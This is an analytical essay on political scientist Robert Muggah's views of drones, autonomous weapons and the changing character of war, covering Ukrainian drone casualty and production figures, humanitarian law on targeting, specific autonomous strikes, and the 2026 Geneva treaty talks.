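# Robert Muggah on Artificial Intelligence, Autonomous Weapons and the Changing Character of War

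## Robert Muggah's work and the terms of the debate

Robert Muggah is a Canadian political scientist who writes about security, including guns, organised crime, cities and, increasingly, relations between large powers. He was born in Toronto in 1974, took his doctorate at Oxford and has spent most of his career in research institutes and consulting. His comments on drones and military artificial intelligence are part of a crowded debate. Russia and Ukraine have both come to rely on drones since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and some of those drones can now find a target without a pilot. Diplomats in Geneva have argued for more than a decade about whether to restrict such weapons. Muggah's main text on the subject, Muggah and Medish (2025) in *The Great Rewiring*, is an essay about world order that covers military autonomy as one of its topics. His co-author, Mark Medish, is a former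 official of the US Treasury and the National Security Council.

### Career and interests

Muggah's first field was small arms. According to his Small Wars Journal biography, *Robert Muggah*, he directed research from 2000 to 2011 at the Small Arms Survey, a Geneva centre that studies the trade in guns and light weapons and the harm they cause. He also designed interactive maps of arms transfers and homicide. In 2010 he co-founded the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian research and advocacy organisation that works on what it calls citizen, digital and climate security. Much of his writing from those years is about crime.

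Muggah also co-founded SecDev, a digital intelligence company in Ottawa that sells risk analysis to governments, companies and international organisations. He runs its geopolitics and forecasting portfolio. The World Economic Forum's *Robert Muggah* page lists Bytedance (the owner of TikTok), Google, Meta and the consultancy McKinsey among his clients, and he also advises venture capital firms. He has a small commercial tie to drones through Bioverse, a company he co-founded that flies fixed-wing aircraft over forests to measure biodiversity.

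No weapons maker is among the clients named in these biographies, but SecDev has a commercial interest in the argument of *The Great Rewiring*. The company sells analysis of a disorderly world, and the essay, which first ran on SecDev's own site, is about a world growing more disorderly. Readers persuaded by it are possible customers. That doesn't make the essay wrong, but it is a reason to check its claims against evidence from other sources.

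Since 2018 Muggah has also advised on the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report, an annual survey of global risks. The 2026 edition drew on answers from more than 1,300 people, as the Dutch news site IO+ reported in *Global risks are rising, and the future looks stormy, WEF warns* (2026). Such a survey is good evidence of what influential people fear, but rather poor evidence of how likely those fears are to come true. The same caution applies to much writing about geopolitical risk.

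His most direct involvement in AI policy came in 2022, when he set up what his World Economic Forum biography describes as a global task force on AI ethics and safety, with members from the Americas, Europe, Africa and South and Southeast Asia. This is probably the task force on "predictive analytics" that the Igarapé Institute ran with New America, a Washington think tank, since the dates and subject match. Predictive analytics is software that uses past data to estimate what will happen next. The Igarapé Institute's *Technical Notes* give civilian examples: deciding where to place police patrols, preventing illegal deforestation, and improving public transport and energy use.

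The Igarapé Institute's *Global Task Force on Predictive Analytics for Security and Sustainable Development* (2024) focuses on developing countries and their cities. Members met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear without revealing who said it, so the proceedings don't show Muggah's personal opinions. Igarapé and a second institute later issued a policy paper, *Bridging the AI Governance Divide*, which Gordon LaForge co-wrote. LaForge (2024) illustrated the imbalance behind the project in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*. He reported that 101 of the 109 most important machine learning models came from the United States, Western Europe or China, which means most countries will be using AI built elsewhere.

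### What he has written

Muggah came to AI through policing. In a World Economic Forum article from the 2010s, he asked what happens when software can predict a crime before anyone commits it. In another article for the Forum, he wrote that real-time data could reduce incidents by as much as 40%. He took up the evidence in *Does Predictive Policing Work?*, an article for the security outlet The Cipher Brief. He could be warier, as in the title of his Americas Quarterly article "Brazil's Risky Bet on Tech to Fight Crime". Many of his other articles there are about gangs, prisons and the flow of guns into Haiti.

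By 2023 Muggah's main worry about AI was what governments would do with it at home. The Daily Star's *Robert Muggah* page dates his column "AI and the Global South" to 5 March 2023, with a summary warning that predictive tools would strengthen surveillance by authoritarian regimes. In what is apparently the same column, which Addis Fortune (2023) printed a day earlier, he argues that importing AI tools could do poorer countries more harm than good if they do not yet have institutions to govern them. One could extend that argument to imported weapons, but he does not do so in the column, which is about civilian government.

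Muggah was writing about world order before he wrote about AI. In the late 2010s he and the political scientist Yves Tiberghien co-wrote an article arguing that American dominance was ending and that several powers would share power instead. At about the same time he wrote a much more optimistic piece with the psychologist Steven Pinker on why democracy was doing better than people feared. *Terra Incognita: 100 Maps to Survive the Next 100 Years* (2020), which he wrote with the economist Ian Goldin, is an atlas of global problems in general. He is also a columnist for the magazine *Foreign Policy*.

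His view of war has darkened over this period. In an article that the World Economic Forum published in Chinese on 15 February 2019, he said that there were fewer wars than in the twentieth century and that fewer people were dying violently, although conflicts had become harder to end. A more recent article opens with a count of 61 wars in 2024, the most since 1946. The pandemic and then the invasion of Ukraine came between the two articles. He thought the pandemic was tipping the world into a volatile new era. StrategicRISK's *Systemic risks affect entire markets* reports that he treated the invasion as a systemic risk, one that spreads beyond a single industry through finance and food supplies.

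When Muggah and Medish wrote in October 2025 that the war in Ukraine was speeding up a redistribution of power, Muggah had been making much of that argument for years, though he added drones to it late. The essay's confident claims about the world order therefore rest on a longer body of work than its remarks about military technology do.

Those remarks are brief. *The Great Rewiring* is an essay for general readers and cites no studies. It mentions drones three times and uses the word "autonomy" once, in a sentence about Washington and Beijing watching "how cheaply autonomy can be fielded and countered". It never uses the phrase "artificial intelligence". Muggah and Medish do not define autonomy or take a position on whether a machine may choose whom to kill or whether states should agree a treaty. Because they wrote the essay together, readers cannot attribute any particular sentence to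 Muggah alone.

He has kept writing about AI since. In a 2026 article he called the description of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) as a race "comforting – and wrong". Another article, which the World Economic Forum's *Climate Action and Waste Reduction* page dates to 6 August 2026, lists AI with war, cyberattacks and climate change among chief executives' worries. Judging by their titles and summaries, none of his articles for the World Economic Forum or Americas Quarterly is about autonomous weapons.

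### Character, drones and autonomy

Writers on strategy separate the nature of war from its character. War's nature, organised violence for political ends, persists, an idea they usually trace to the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. Its character is how people fight in a given period, including their weapons, organisation and pace of operations. Ruben Stewart, who advises the International Committee of the Red Cross on new military technology, follows this usage in *The shifting battlefield* (2025), writing that the character of armed conflict is changing as inventions move from the laboratory to the front.

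Politicians use these terms more loosely. As British prime minister, Keir Starmer wrote in his preface to the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, quoted in the University of Glasgow's *Is Ukraine the future of war?*, that "the very nature of warfare is being transformed" in Ukraine. Strictly speaking, he meant its character, because Russia and Ukraine are still fighting over who governs a territory, and a new weapon does not alter that. The Glasgow article also discusses Giulio Douhet, the Italian theorist who saw the future of war in the first military aeroplanes. He correctly predicted that the sky would become a battlefield, but he also expected that bombing cities would end wars quickly, which it did not. Forecasts based on one new machine have often been right about the machine but too confident about its consequences.

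A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, whether or not a person steers it. The term covers vehicles in the air, on land and at sea, all of which Molloy includes in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many drones are not autonomous weapons. For example, a soldier who watches a video feed and flies a quadcopter into a trench has chosen the target personally. If the quadcopter can also hold its course when the enemy jams the radio link, the flying is partly automatic, but the soldier still chooses the target. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* also distinguishes autonomous weapons by the "critical functions" of selecting a target and attacking it.

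Soldiers under attack may be unable to tell a remotely piloted drone from an autonomous one. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, opens with a captured Russian's account of his time at the front: "I did not see a single Ukrainian soldier. Only drones." His account doesn't show how much the drones did without human control. CSIS found mostly partial autonomy. People still oversaw the decision to attack, and fully autonomous warfare was an aspiration.

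Reports from 2026 have made part of that verdict out of date. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, the international lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier in which AI identified the targets and ten drones came down on a field, killing at least two soldiers. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the area selected for the attack. The attack shows that the weapon exists and works, though not that armies now fight this way routinely.

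The Bakhmut attack also tests definitions of autonomous weapons, and two that Human Rights Watch has used can give different results. In a report calling for a pre-emptive ban, Human Rights Watch (2016) wrote of weapons that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control over individual attacks". The wording in its *Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) is "without any human input or interaction". Somebody picked the field near Bakhmut and decided when to launch, so a government that wanted to keep such a weapon could say that this was human input and that the second definition does not cover it. The first plainly does, because no person chose the individual soldiers as targets. The definition of an autonomous weapon given above also covers it, because that definition depends on who selects the target after activation.

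AI that recommends targets differs from AI that attacks them. In the first case, software sifts images, intercepted calls or location data and proposes a person or a building as a target, and an officer approves or refuses the strike. The weapon used may be an ordinary bomb. A human formally makes the decision, but how much control the officer has depends on whether they understand why the software made its proposal and have time to check it. Human Rights Watch has warned that an operator with too little insight into how a system reaches its results may be unable to scrutinise the targets it recommends. Human control is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on how far a person understands a particular attack, decides on it and can stop it. An officer who approves a long list of targets in a few minutes may have little more control than one who launches an autonomous drone.

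### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds all sides, whoever started the war. The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids attacking even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Those who plan and carry out an attack must also take feasible precautions, which include verifying the target, choosing means that spare civilians where possible, and calling off the strike if the target turns out to be civilian.

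A case from July 2026 illustrates these rules. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026), a scholar of humanitarian law, describes how Russian drones flew at the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia outside their operators' control, using software trained to find fuel canisters. There were canisters near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing three of them, aged 19, 41 and 48. Moffett calls it the first reported use of such weapons against civilians, though he accepts that the civilians were not the target.

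He objects on legal grounds to the targeting of the canisters. A fuel canister is civilian property unless it serves some military purpose, and software that treats every canister as a target doesn't check whether it does. Moffett thinks this likely amounts to a war crime. A navigation error caused the three deaths, which raises the separate issue of precautions. A piloted drone can also miss, but a pilot who sees people running across the screen can sometimes turn the drone away, and nobody was in a position to do that here.

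The law of war addresses people, because its proportionality rule compares the harm someone expects from an attack with the advantage they anticipate. *Military and killer robots*, published by Stop Killer Robots, concludes that autonomous weapons would lack the judgment such rules require. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the law governs human decisions and fails to capture attacks in which a machine selects the targets. A commander could reply that they exercised the required judgment before launch, when they chose the weapon, area and time. Much of the disagreement over autonomous weapons is about when that reply is good enough.

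States have conducted that argument mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including ones on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2013, six months after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched, the treaty's member states agreed to begin talks on what CCW documents call "lethal autonomous weapons systems". They were due to decide at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 whether to negotiate a treaty on these weapons.

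## How cheap drones and software are changing war, spreading and raising the risk of escalation

Muggah and Medish write that when foreign aid deliveries to Ukraine slow, the country improvises with drones and domestic production, and when Russia's factories speed up, the front moves a few kilometres with heavy losses. They conclude that states now fight with "factories, software updates, and seabed surveys" as well as brigades. Factories replace the drones an army loses every day, and software updates keep those drones useful after the enemy changes its jamming. Seabed surveys are part of a separate contest over pipelines and data cables, which saboteurs can damage far from any front. Washington and Beijing are watching to learn how cheaply an army can field autonomous systems and how cheaply its opponent can counter them.

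This is a claim about the character of war, and Ukrainian officials publish enough numbers to test a good part of it.

### How many casualties drones cause

Drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026, according to Ukrainian Defence Ministry figures reported in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026). Ukraine's General Staff reported 46,230 Russian casualties in September and attributed 32,739 of them, about 70%, to drones. Molloy attributes about 80% of battlefield casualties to drones, along with 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov cited a higher figure of 95% in September, according to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026).

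Fedorov was counting strikes, many of which hurt nobody. A drone can miss or hit an empty truck, so drones could carry out 95% of strikes but cause 70% of casualties. The gap between 70% and 80% is harder to explain. The September figure covers one month and only soldiers killed or "irrecoverably wounded", which presumably leaves out those who soon return to duty. Molloy's is a general assessment from a study of the war between mid-2024 and mid-2026. The figures also depend on which weapon is credited with a casualty. Molloy says drones supply 86% of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders, so a drone has often found the soldier whom a shell then kills.

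The way Ukraine counts could push the drone figure up or down. Units film each hit and upload the video to Delta, the army's battlefield data system, and Brave1, a government technology body, checks it. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*, reported that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's separate drone branch, says the real toll is higher because his pilots count only losses verified this way. But units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for more drones and other equipment, which gives them a reason to claim doubtful hits. Two crews might also film the same casualty, which could then be counted twice.

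All of these figures come from Ukrainian officials or from research that relies heavily on Ukrainian participants. Still, the September drone count would have to be more than 40% too high for drones to have caused fewer than half of that month's casualties. The change in tactics is perhaps better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's count. A Ukrainian military spokesman said in September that the zone in which drones make movement deadly reached 20 kilometres, and that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults. Rushton notes that drones have taken over many of the tank's roles on both sides.

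Despite these changes, the war still takes many lives. Russian infantry still have to cross that zone, now mostly without armour. On some parts of the front they survive for an average of 20 to 35 minutes, according to an estimate by Russian military bloggers in CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones*. Total Russian casualties have passed 1.5 million, and Ukrainian commanders estimate that up to 70% of them are deaths rather than injuries, according to *Russia's Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded* by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet. Muggah and Medish say "not just with brigades", and the word "just" matters because factories have increased Russia's need for soldiers at least as much as they have reduced it.

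### Production, software and accuracy

Molloy writes that seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft whose pilots wear goggles that show the camera's view. In July 2026 President Zelensky said Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed to make 20 million, Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*.

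*Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026), published in October, uses ministry figures for state purchases, not production. Compared with the same months of 2025, the procurement agency ordered 5.5 times as many drones and received almost 3.7 times as many, which is a rise of about 270% rather than 370%. Nearly all of Ukraine's drones are short-range. *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports that factories were making about 300 long-range drones a day in August, with plans for 1,000. At 300 a day, long-range drones make up about 1% of Zelensky's total.

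Drones partly made up for interrupted aid to Ukraine. Molloy describes FPV drones as especially important when Ukraine runs short of artillery shells, which fits the essay. But she also says that further growth in output depends on continued international funding. Production depends on imports too. China makes 90 to 98% of the permanent magnets used in drone motors, according to the industry specialist Andreas Urbanski, in an analysis summarised by Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. Ukrainian firms have been replacing Chinese aircraft with their own, such as the "Shmavik" in place of the Mavic, but a Ukrainian drone may still contain Chinese parts. Muggah and Medish concede much of this when they write that innovation will not be enough without long-term support.

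The evidence for "software updates" is stronger, though many of the updates are to hardware. Molloy measures the cycle of innovation in weeks. In 2023, for example, most FPV drones used two radio bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they operated anywhere from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither side had enough jammers to cover the whole range along the front. Pilots also moved from analogue video, which an enemy could watch by tuning a receiver to the right frequency, to digital links that hop between frequencies. Kateryna Bezsudna, who runs a Ukrainian defence start-up accelerator, says in Daily Maverick's *Crossed wires* (2026) that a new product has about six months before Russia finds a countermeasure. Both estimates can be right, since engineers can change a radio faster than they can bring out a new drone.

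Her six months are also the best argument against assuming that drones will stay as dominant as they are now. Countermeasures regularly make whole models useless, though designers have so far found a way round each one. Some drones now trail a hair-thin fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's signals and cannot be jammed. Others have software that takes over near the target, so they can continue without a radio link. Armies have begun to send drones to intercept other drones, and a cheap, reliable interceptor would do more to counter these weapons than another jammer.

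It is hard to establish how much the software improves accuracy, because few reliable figures compare the same type of drone against similar targets under the same jamming, with the guidance on and off. Manufacturers also have an interest in quoting good results. A rough calculation suggests plenty of room for improvement. Ten million drones a year is about 830,000 a month, or some 25 for every Russian casualty that Ukraine attributed to drones in September. Drones also scout, carry supplies, attack vehicles and sit in storage, so this ratio is not a miss rate.

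People still fly most of the small drones. Choussat (2026) writes that pilots steer them by radio or fibre-optic cable and that AI, where crews use it, generally handles only the last part of the attack. The casualty figures are therefore good evidence of what cheap drones can do but much weaker evidence about autonomy, which Muggah and Medish say the great powers are watching. Attacks by fully autonomous drones are a small and recent part of the record.

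### From sabotage to a wider war

The essay's argument that these changes could lead to a larger war starts with hybrid attacks, meaning sabotage, jamming, cyber intrusion or drone harassment kept below the level that would provoke full military retaliation. Muggah and Medish argue that the damage from such attacks adds up over time. By the time they wrote, drones and cyberattacks had disrupted airports in Denmark and Poland, as Hjelmgaard reported for USA Today in *Clash that could expand* (2025). The World Economic Forum's *Why global cooperation is more important than ever* (2025) lists munitions factories and undersea cables among the targets of sabotage across the West.

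Muggah told Hjelmgaard that Russia was striking across borders, hitting energy grids and testing NATO's airspace, and that each such action "risks a clash that could expand horizontally", that is, to more countries. The attacker has to guess where the other side's limit lies, and a drone meant to close an airport for an afternoon could hit an airliner. But these actions can also be read as a sign that deterrence is still working to some extent, since an attacker who takes trouble to stay below a limit is evidently afraid of crossing it.

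The second premise is that nuclear restraint has weakened. Muggah and Medish cite Moscow's repeated nuclear signalling, its deployment of tactical warheads in Belarus, China's growing arsenal and the approaching end of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. They add, however, that taboos have weakened "without crossing thresholds". They do not connect this to drones, but Ukraine now sends large numbers of cheap long-range drones into Russia, a nuclear-armed state, and plans to send many more. Russia has not responded with a nuclear weapon. That is some evidence that the taboo is stronger than the essay suggests, although a few years without a catastrophe can't show that the risk is low.

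Muggah has gone further in his own name, telling Hjelmgaard that there are signs, to a degree, of a "global war being fought across multiple domains without ever being formally announced". He said his forecasting models showed a growing risk of global conflict, including nuclear conflict. Hjelmgaard gives no probability from them, so nobody can check later whether they were right. He does cite the prediction market Polymarket, which put the chance of Russia invading a NATO country by June 2026 at 11%. Bettors therefore thought an invasion unlikely, though Hjelmgaard thought the figure appeared to support Muggah's view.

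Therese Pettersson, a senior analyst at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden, disagreed with the larger claim. She told Hjelmgaard that border disputes that diplomats used to settle now turn quickly into fighting, but that she saw no "real signs that conflicts are becoming increasingly global in scale". Her data concern many wars happening at once rather than one war that spreads.

*Why we must rethink conflict prevention and peacebuilding in a fractured world* (Muggah, 2025) opens with a figure of 61 wars in 2024. Uppsala's figure of 61 is for armed conflicts involving a state, and only 11 of them reached its threshold for a war, 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Muggah also writes that arms-control treaties are crumbling and that the race for dominance in AI adds to instability. He does not discuss drones or explain how the AI race would start a war.

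### Technological lock-in and two patrols

In *The Great Rewiring*, Muggah and Medish describe a "technological lock-in" in which rival powers come to depend on separate systems of chips, AI models and standards. They say this makes crises harder to manage because the two systems "literally do not talk to each other".

For now, those systems are less separate than this suggests. Vision of Humanity reports that Russia's V2U attack drone, which identifies targets without an operator, runs on chips from the American company Nvidia. More than 80,000 components in American weapons depend on minerals that China controls. Chinese AI models that are free to download have spread worldwide, and people have downloaded the Qwen family alone more than a billion times. Export controls could still push the two sides apart, so lock-in is best read as a forecast.

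If the forecast comes true, would incompatible systems be what makes a crisis dangerous? The following example is hypothetical and does not come from Muggah and Medish. Two rival states each send an armed, uncrewed boat to guard the same undersea cable. One navy has set its boat to fire on any vessel that comes within 500 metres and ignores a warning. The other has set its boat to approach and inspect anything that lingers near the cable. The second boat closes in. The first transmits a warning in a format the second boat's software can't read, and opens fire forty seconds later.

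Making the two boats' systems compatible would not prevent the shooting. Even with the same chips and a common warning format, the second boat would keep approaching because its instructions are to inspect, and the first would still fire. The shooting probably wouldn't happen if each boat had to stop at 1,000 metres and wait for an officer's decision, and the two naval headquarters had a telephone line that both answered, even if the boats' systems were incompatible and could exchange no information.

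On this reasoning, speed and poor communication between governments cause most of the risk of escalation. Incompatible systems add some risk too, because a boat that can't identify what it has met is more likely to fire by mistake. A common warning signal would help where the two sides' instructions don't conflict. But American and Soviet forces used separate equipment throughout the Cold War, and the direct line their governments set up between their capitals after the Cuban missile crisis didn't require their weapons to be compatible.

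Militaries are under pressure to act faster. Vision of Humanity reports that in several recent conflicts AI has cut the time for reviewing and authorising a strike from about a day to about 20 seconds. Those strikes were on chosen targets, not chance encounters at sea, but an officer with 20 seconds has no time to telephone anyone. Muggah and Medish write, in their passage on nuclear arms control, that "dialogue is scarce", and this lack of dialogue explains the danger better than lock-in does.

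### How the weapons spread

Muggah and Medish describe guided weapons, jamming and commercial satellite images as "laboratories for the next conflict, and for export". The idea is that a war on this scale tests equipment in ways no exercise can, and that foreign buyers will pay for the result. Ukrainian politicians already promote their country's drones this way. Oleksandra Ustinova, a member of parliament, has said, "If your drone hasn't been tested in Ukraine, it's still just a toy". Daily Maverick lists the United States, Britain, Germany and Poland among the countries positioning themselves for joint ventures with Ukrainian firms. A joint venture passes on designs and experience, which can spread further than a shipment of finished drones.

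Armed drones were already spreading before these developments. Three countries had them in 2010 and more than 40 by 2024, according to Molloy, who puts the present number at 118. The jump to 118 is so steep that the two latest counts probably define an armed drone differently. Vision of Humanity reports 364 drone strikes worldwide in 2018 and more than 42,000 in 2025, and much of that rise presumably comes from Ukraine. But Goxho (2026) also points to the Persian Gulf and Burkina Faso, and argues that rich states no longer control a technology they once regarded as their own.

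Criminal groups have hardly needed arms exports, because they can buy drones online and attach the explosives themselves. In October 2017, Mexican authorities seized a commercial quadcopter carrying a homemade bomb, one of the first documented cases in the country, according to CSIS's *Illicit Innovation*. The conflict monitor ACLED has since recorded about 670 incidents involving armed drones in Latin America, more than 72% of them between January 2025 and August 2026, Amaya reported for CNN in *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America*. Colombia accounts for 97 of the 182 municipalities affected.

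Paddy Ginn of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime told Amaya that these groups were learning from the tactics used in Ukraine, not necessarily importing military hardware. He has compared the drone to the Kalashnikov rifle, and doubts that arms control, which struggled with the rifle, can do better with the drone. If he is right, restrictions on weapons exports would not block the way criminals are getting armed drones. The experts Amaya consulted knew of no case so far of organised crime in the region using kamikaze drones, which explode on impact.

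In Haiti, the state uses drones against gangs. Muggah discussed the campaign in the Inter-American Dialogue's *What's Behind the Use of Drones in Haiti's Conflict?*, a set of expert comments that followed a Human Rights Watch report of March 2026. Police, soldiers and private contractors had flown more than 140 drone operations in Port-au-Prince since early 2025, killing at least 1,243 people, including at least 60 civilians, 17 of them children. Muggah mentions only in passing that some gangs are "experimenting with drones themselves". His main point is that the gangs still hold 80 to 90% of the capital, about as much as when the campaign intensified. He writes that drones killed gang members and disrupted their command but cannot reopen schools or restore courts, and that clearing an area without holding it has only a temporary effect.

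Two of the other experts give reasons to judge the campaign less harshly on that measure. Henry Ziemer of CSIS and Diego Da Rin of Crisis Group recall that the gangs were advancing in early 2025 and that the whole city seemed close to falling. If so, a front line that has not moved may count as a result. They agree with Muggah, though, that drones could not retake ground without troops to occupy it. Unlike Ukraine, which has an army to support its drones, Haiti has a weak police force and an international mission that Muggah describes as short of people and money.

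## Letting machines choose targets, and the rules that might limit it

Muggah does not appear to have said clearly, in *The Great Rewiring* or elsewhere, whether a machine may decide whom to kill or whether states should ban weapons that do, so he can't be called a supporter or an opponent of a ban. The essay does make a general argument about how to govern a divided world. Its implications for autonomous weapons depend on how much of the targeting decision people hand over to software, which varies a lot from one weapon to another.

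### Who chose the target

| Attack | Who chose the target | What the software decided | Who could answer for a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pilot steers a drone by video | The pilot | At most, how to keep the drone steady | The pilot and whoever gave the order |
| A drone follows a target that a person has marked | The pilot, before losing the link | How to keep the target in view and hit it | The same people, and perhaps the manufacturer if the software switches targets |
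| The swarm near Bakhmut | People chose the field, but nobody chose the individual soldiers | What to attack in the field | The commander who chose the field and the moment |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | People chose a type of object: fuel tanks at a petrol station | What matched that type, and how to reach it | Whoever chose the fuel tanks and ordered the launch, and the Russian state |

Strikes by piloted drones are relatively easy to investigate. If the pilot hits an ambulance, investigators can ask what was on the screen, and often there is a recording. Target-following software makes only a limited difference when a person still chooses the target. The pilot marks a truck, and if jamming cuts the link for the last few hundred metres, the drone carries on towards it. The case is harder if the software loses the truck behind a bus and follows the bus instead, or if children walk up to the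 truck after the pilot has lost the picture.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks the Bakhmut attack was probably the first time autonomous drones killed anyone. But the UN and the Red Cross had still not confirmed any battlefield use of such weapons by August 2026, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026). If the attack happened as he describes it, and everyone in the field was an enemy soldier still fighting, the commander may not have broken any rule. But the law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a weapon that kills everything in an area would kill them too.

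The Zaporizhzhia drone looked like a small model aeroplane and steered itself with an Nvidia chip that anyone can buy. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths, since the operators had chosen a category of target rather than a particular victim. He argues that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if the weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it.

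But anyone who sends an experimental drone to a petrol station in a city, with no way of calling it back, can foresee that it might kill a bystander. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the accused must generally mean to cause the result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events, and recklessness is usually not enough. This gap in liability also protects a gunner who shells a town carelessly. Autonomous weapons widen it because they create more situations in which nobody knew quite what would happen.

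States are easier to hold to account, at least in principle, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do even if no individual committed a crime. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states that use unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. He complains that the text government experts prepared for the Geneva talks gives those companies no responsibility.

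### Whether a machine should decide

The South African human rights lawyer Heyns (2017) asked whether machines can choose targets and whether they should. If a machine cannot follow the rules of distinction and proportionality, its killing is arbitrary and violates the right to life. Better software might solve that problem, but Heyns was also concerned that giving a machine the power of life and death over people may violate their dignity, however accurate the machine is.

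Human Rights Watch similarly argues that an algorithm reduces the people it targets to objects. It connects this argument to the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers their case. As evidence of public conscience, it cites several opinion surveys in which most respondents opposed fully autonomous weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can outlaw a weapon, which is one reason campaigners want a treaty.

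Artillery is a problem for the dignity argument. A gunner who shells a field from 20 kilometres away has not considered the soldiers in it as individuals either, and few people think that this alone makes the shelling illegal. It is hard to say why the soldiers near Bakhmut suffered a greater indignity than they would have under an artillery barrage. The argument is stronger against a weapon that searches a whole district for days, because by the time it attacks, the commander's decision to launch has little to do with the person the weapon kills.

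Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that machines may become more precise than people. The World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017) presents this reply as incomplete and raises the question of what role people should keep in lethal decisions even if the technology were perfect. Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the weapons maker Anduril and so has an interest in the answer, defended the weapons more bluntly in remarks quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, saying the choice is "between smart weapons and dumb weapons".

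Luckey has a point about dumb weapons. A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, and a device that could recognise a child would be an improvement. But most states have banned anti-personnel landmines, so his comparison is with a weapon they already consider unacceptable. He also leaves out smart weapons that a person aims, which most Ukrainian drone crews use now.

Precision per strike is also the wrong measure if the number of strikes changes. If, hypothetically, software halved the share of attacks that hit civilians but made attacking so easy that the army attacked five times as often, civilian deaths would be two and a half times as high. Common Dreams quotes an Israeli intelligence source who said of Habsora, a system that proposes targets for air strikes in Gaza, that the "emphasis is on quantity and not quality". Officers still approved the strikes, so this isn't evidence about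 autonomous weapons themselves, but it does suggest that an army may use faster targeting to carry out more attacks rather than more careful ones.

The argument about jamming is more practical. If the enemy can cut the radio link, a weapon that needs a pilot may fail, and an army that insists on a pilot will lose drones and perhaps soldiers. Fibre-optic cable and target-following software solve part of this problem while leaving the choice of target to a person. They do not help when a drone has to fly far beyond the front and find something nobody has seen yet, which is where full autonomy is most useful to a commander. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that control is also weakest on these missions. When a drone is jammed behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even afterwards. Military need explains why armies want such weapons, but armies still have a duty to take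 precautions when there is no radio link.

Machine learning systems can reach a goal in ways their designers did not foresee, and in a swarm the decision to attack may come from many machines exchanging data. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that the Red Cross wants a complete ban on systems whose behaviour users cannot predict.

### Rules, bargains and resilience

Muggah and Medish think global governance is still possible despite great-power rivalry. They recommend "rules where possible", credible bargains where rules lack reach, and resilience where neither is enough. They also describe an "age of minilateralism", in which small groups of states act together on urgent matters such as naval patrols or export controls on chips. These groups move faster because they require less of their members. But they have less "legitimacy and coverage", since fewer states have agreed to their arrangements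 or are bound by them, and spoilers can exploit the gaps between groups.

In the essay, none of this is about autonomous weapons, so applying it to them is an inference that Muggah might not accept. If it does apply, a treaty that included the main military powers would be the first choice, because no other option would cover as much. Smaller coalitions and narrower bargains would deal with whatever it could not cover. How much such a treaty could cover became clearer in Geneva in November 2026.

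The CCW's expert group had been working since 2023 on what its mandate called "a set of elements of an instrument". Its Dutch chair revised a draft from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028. In late October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for controls.

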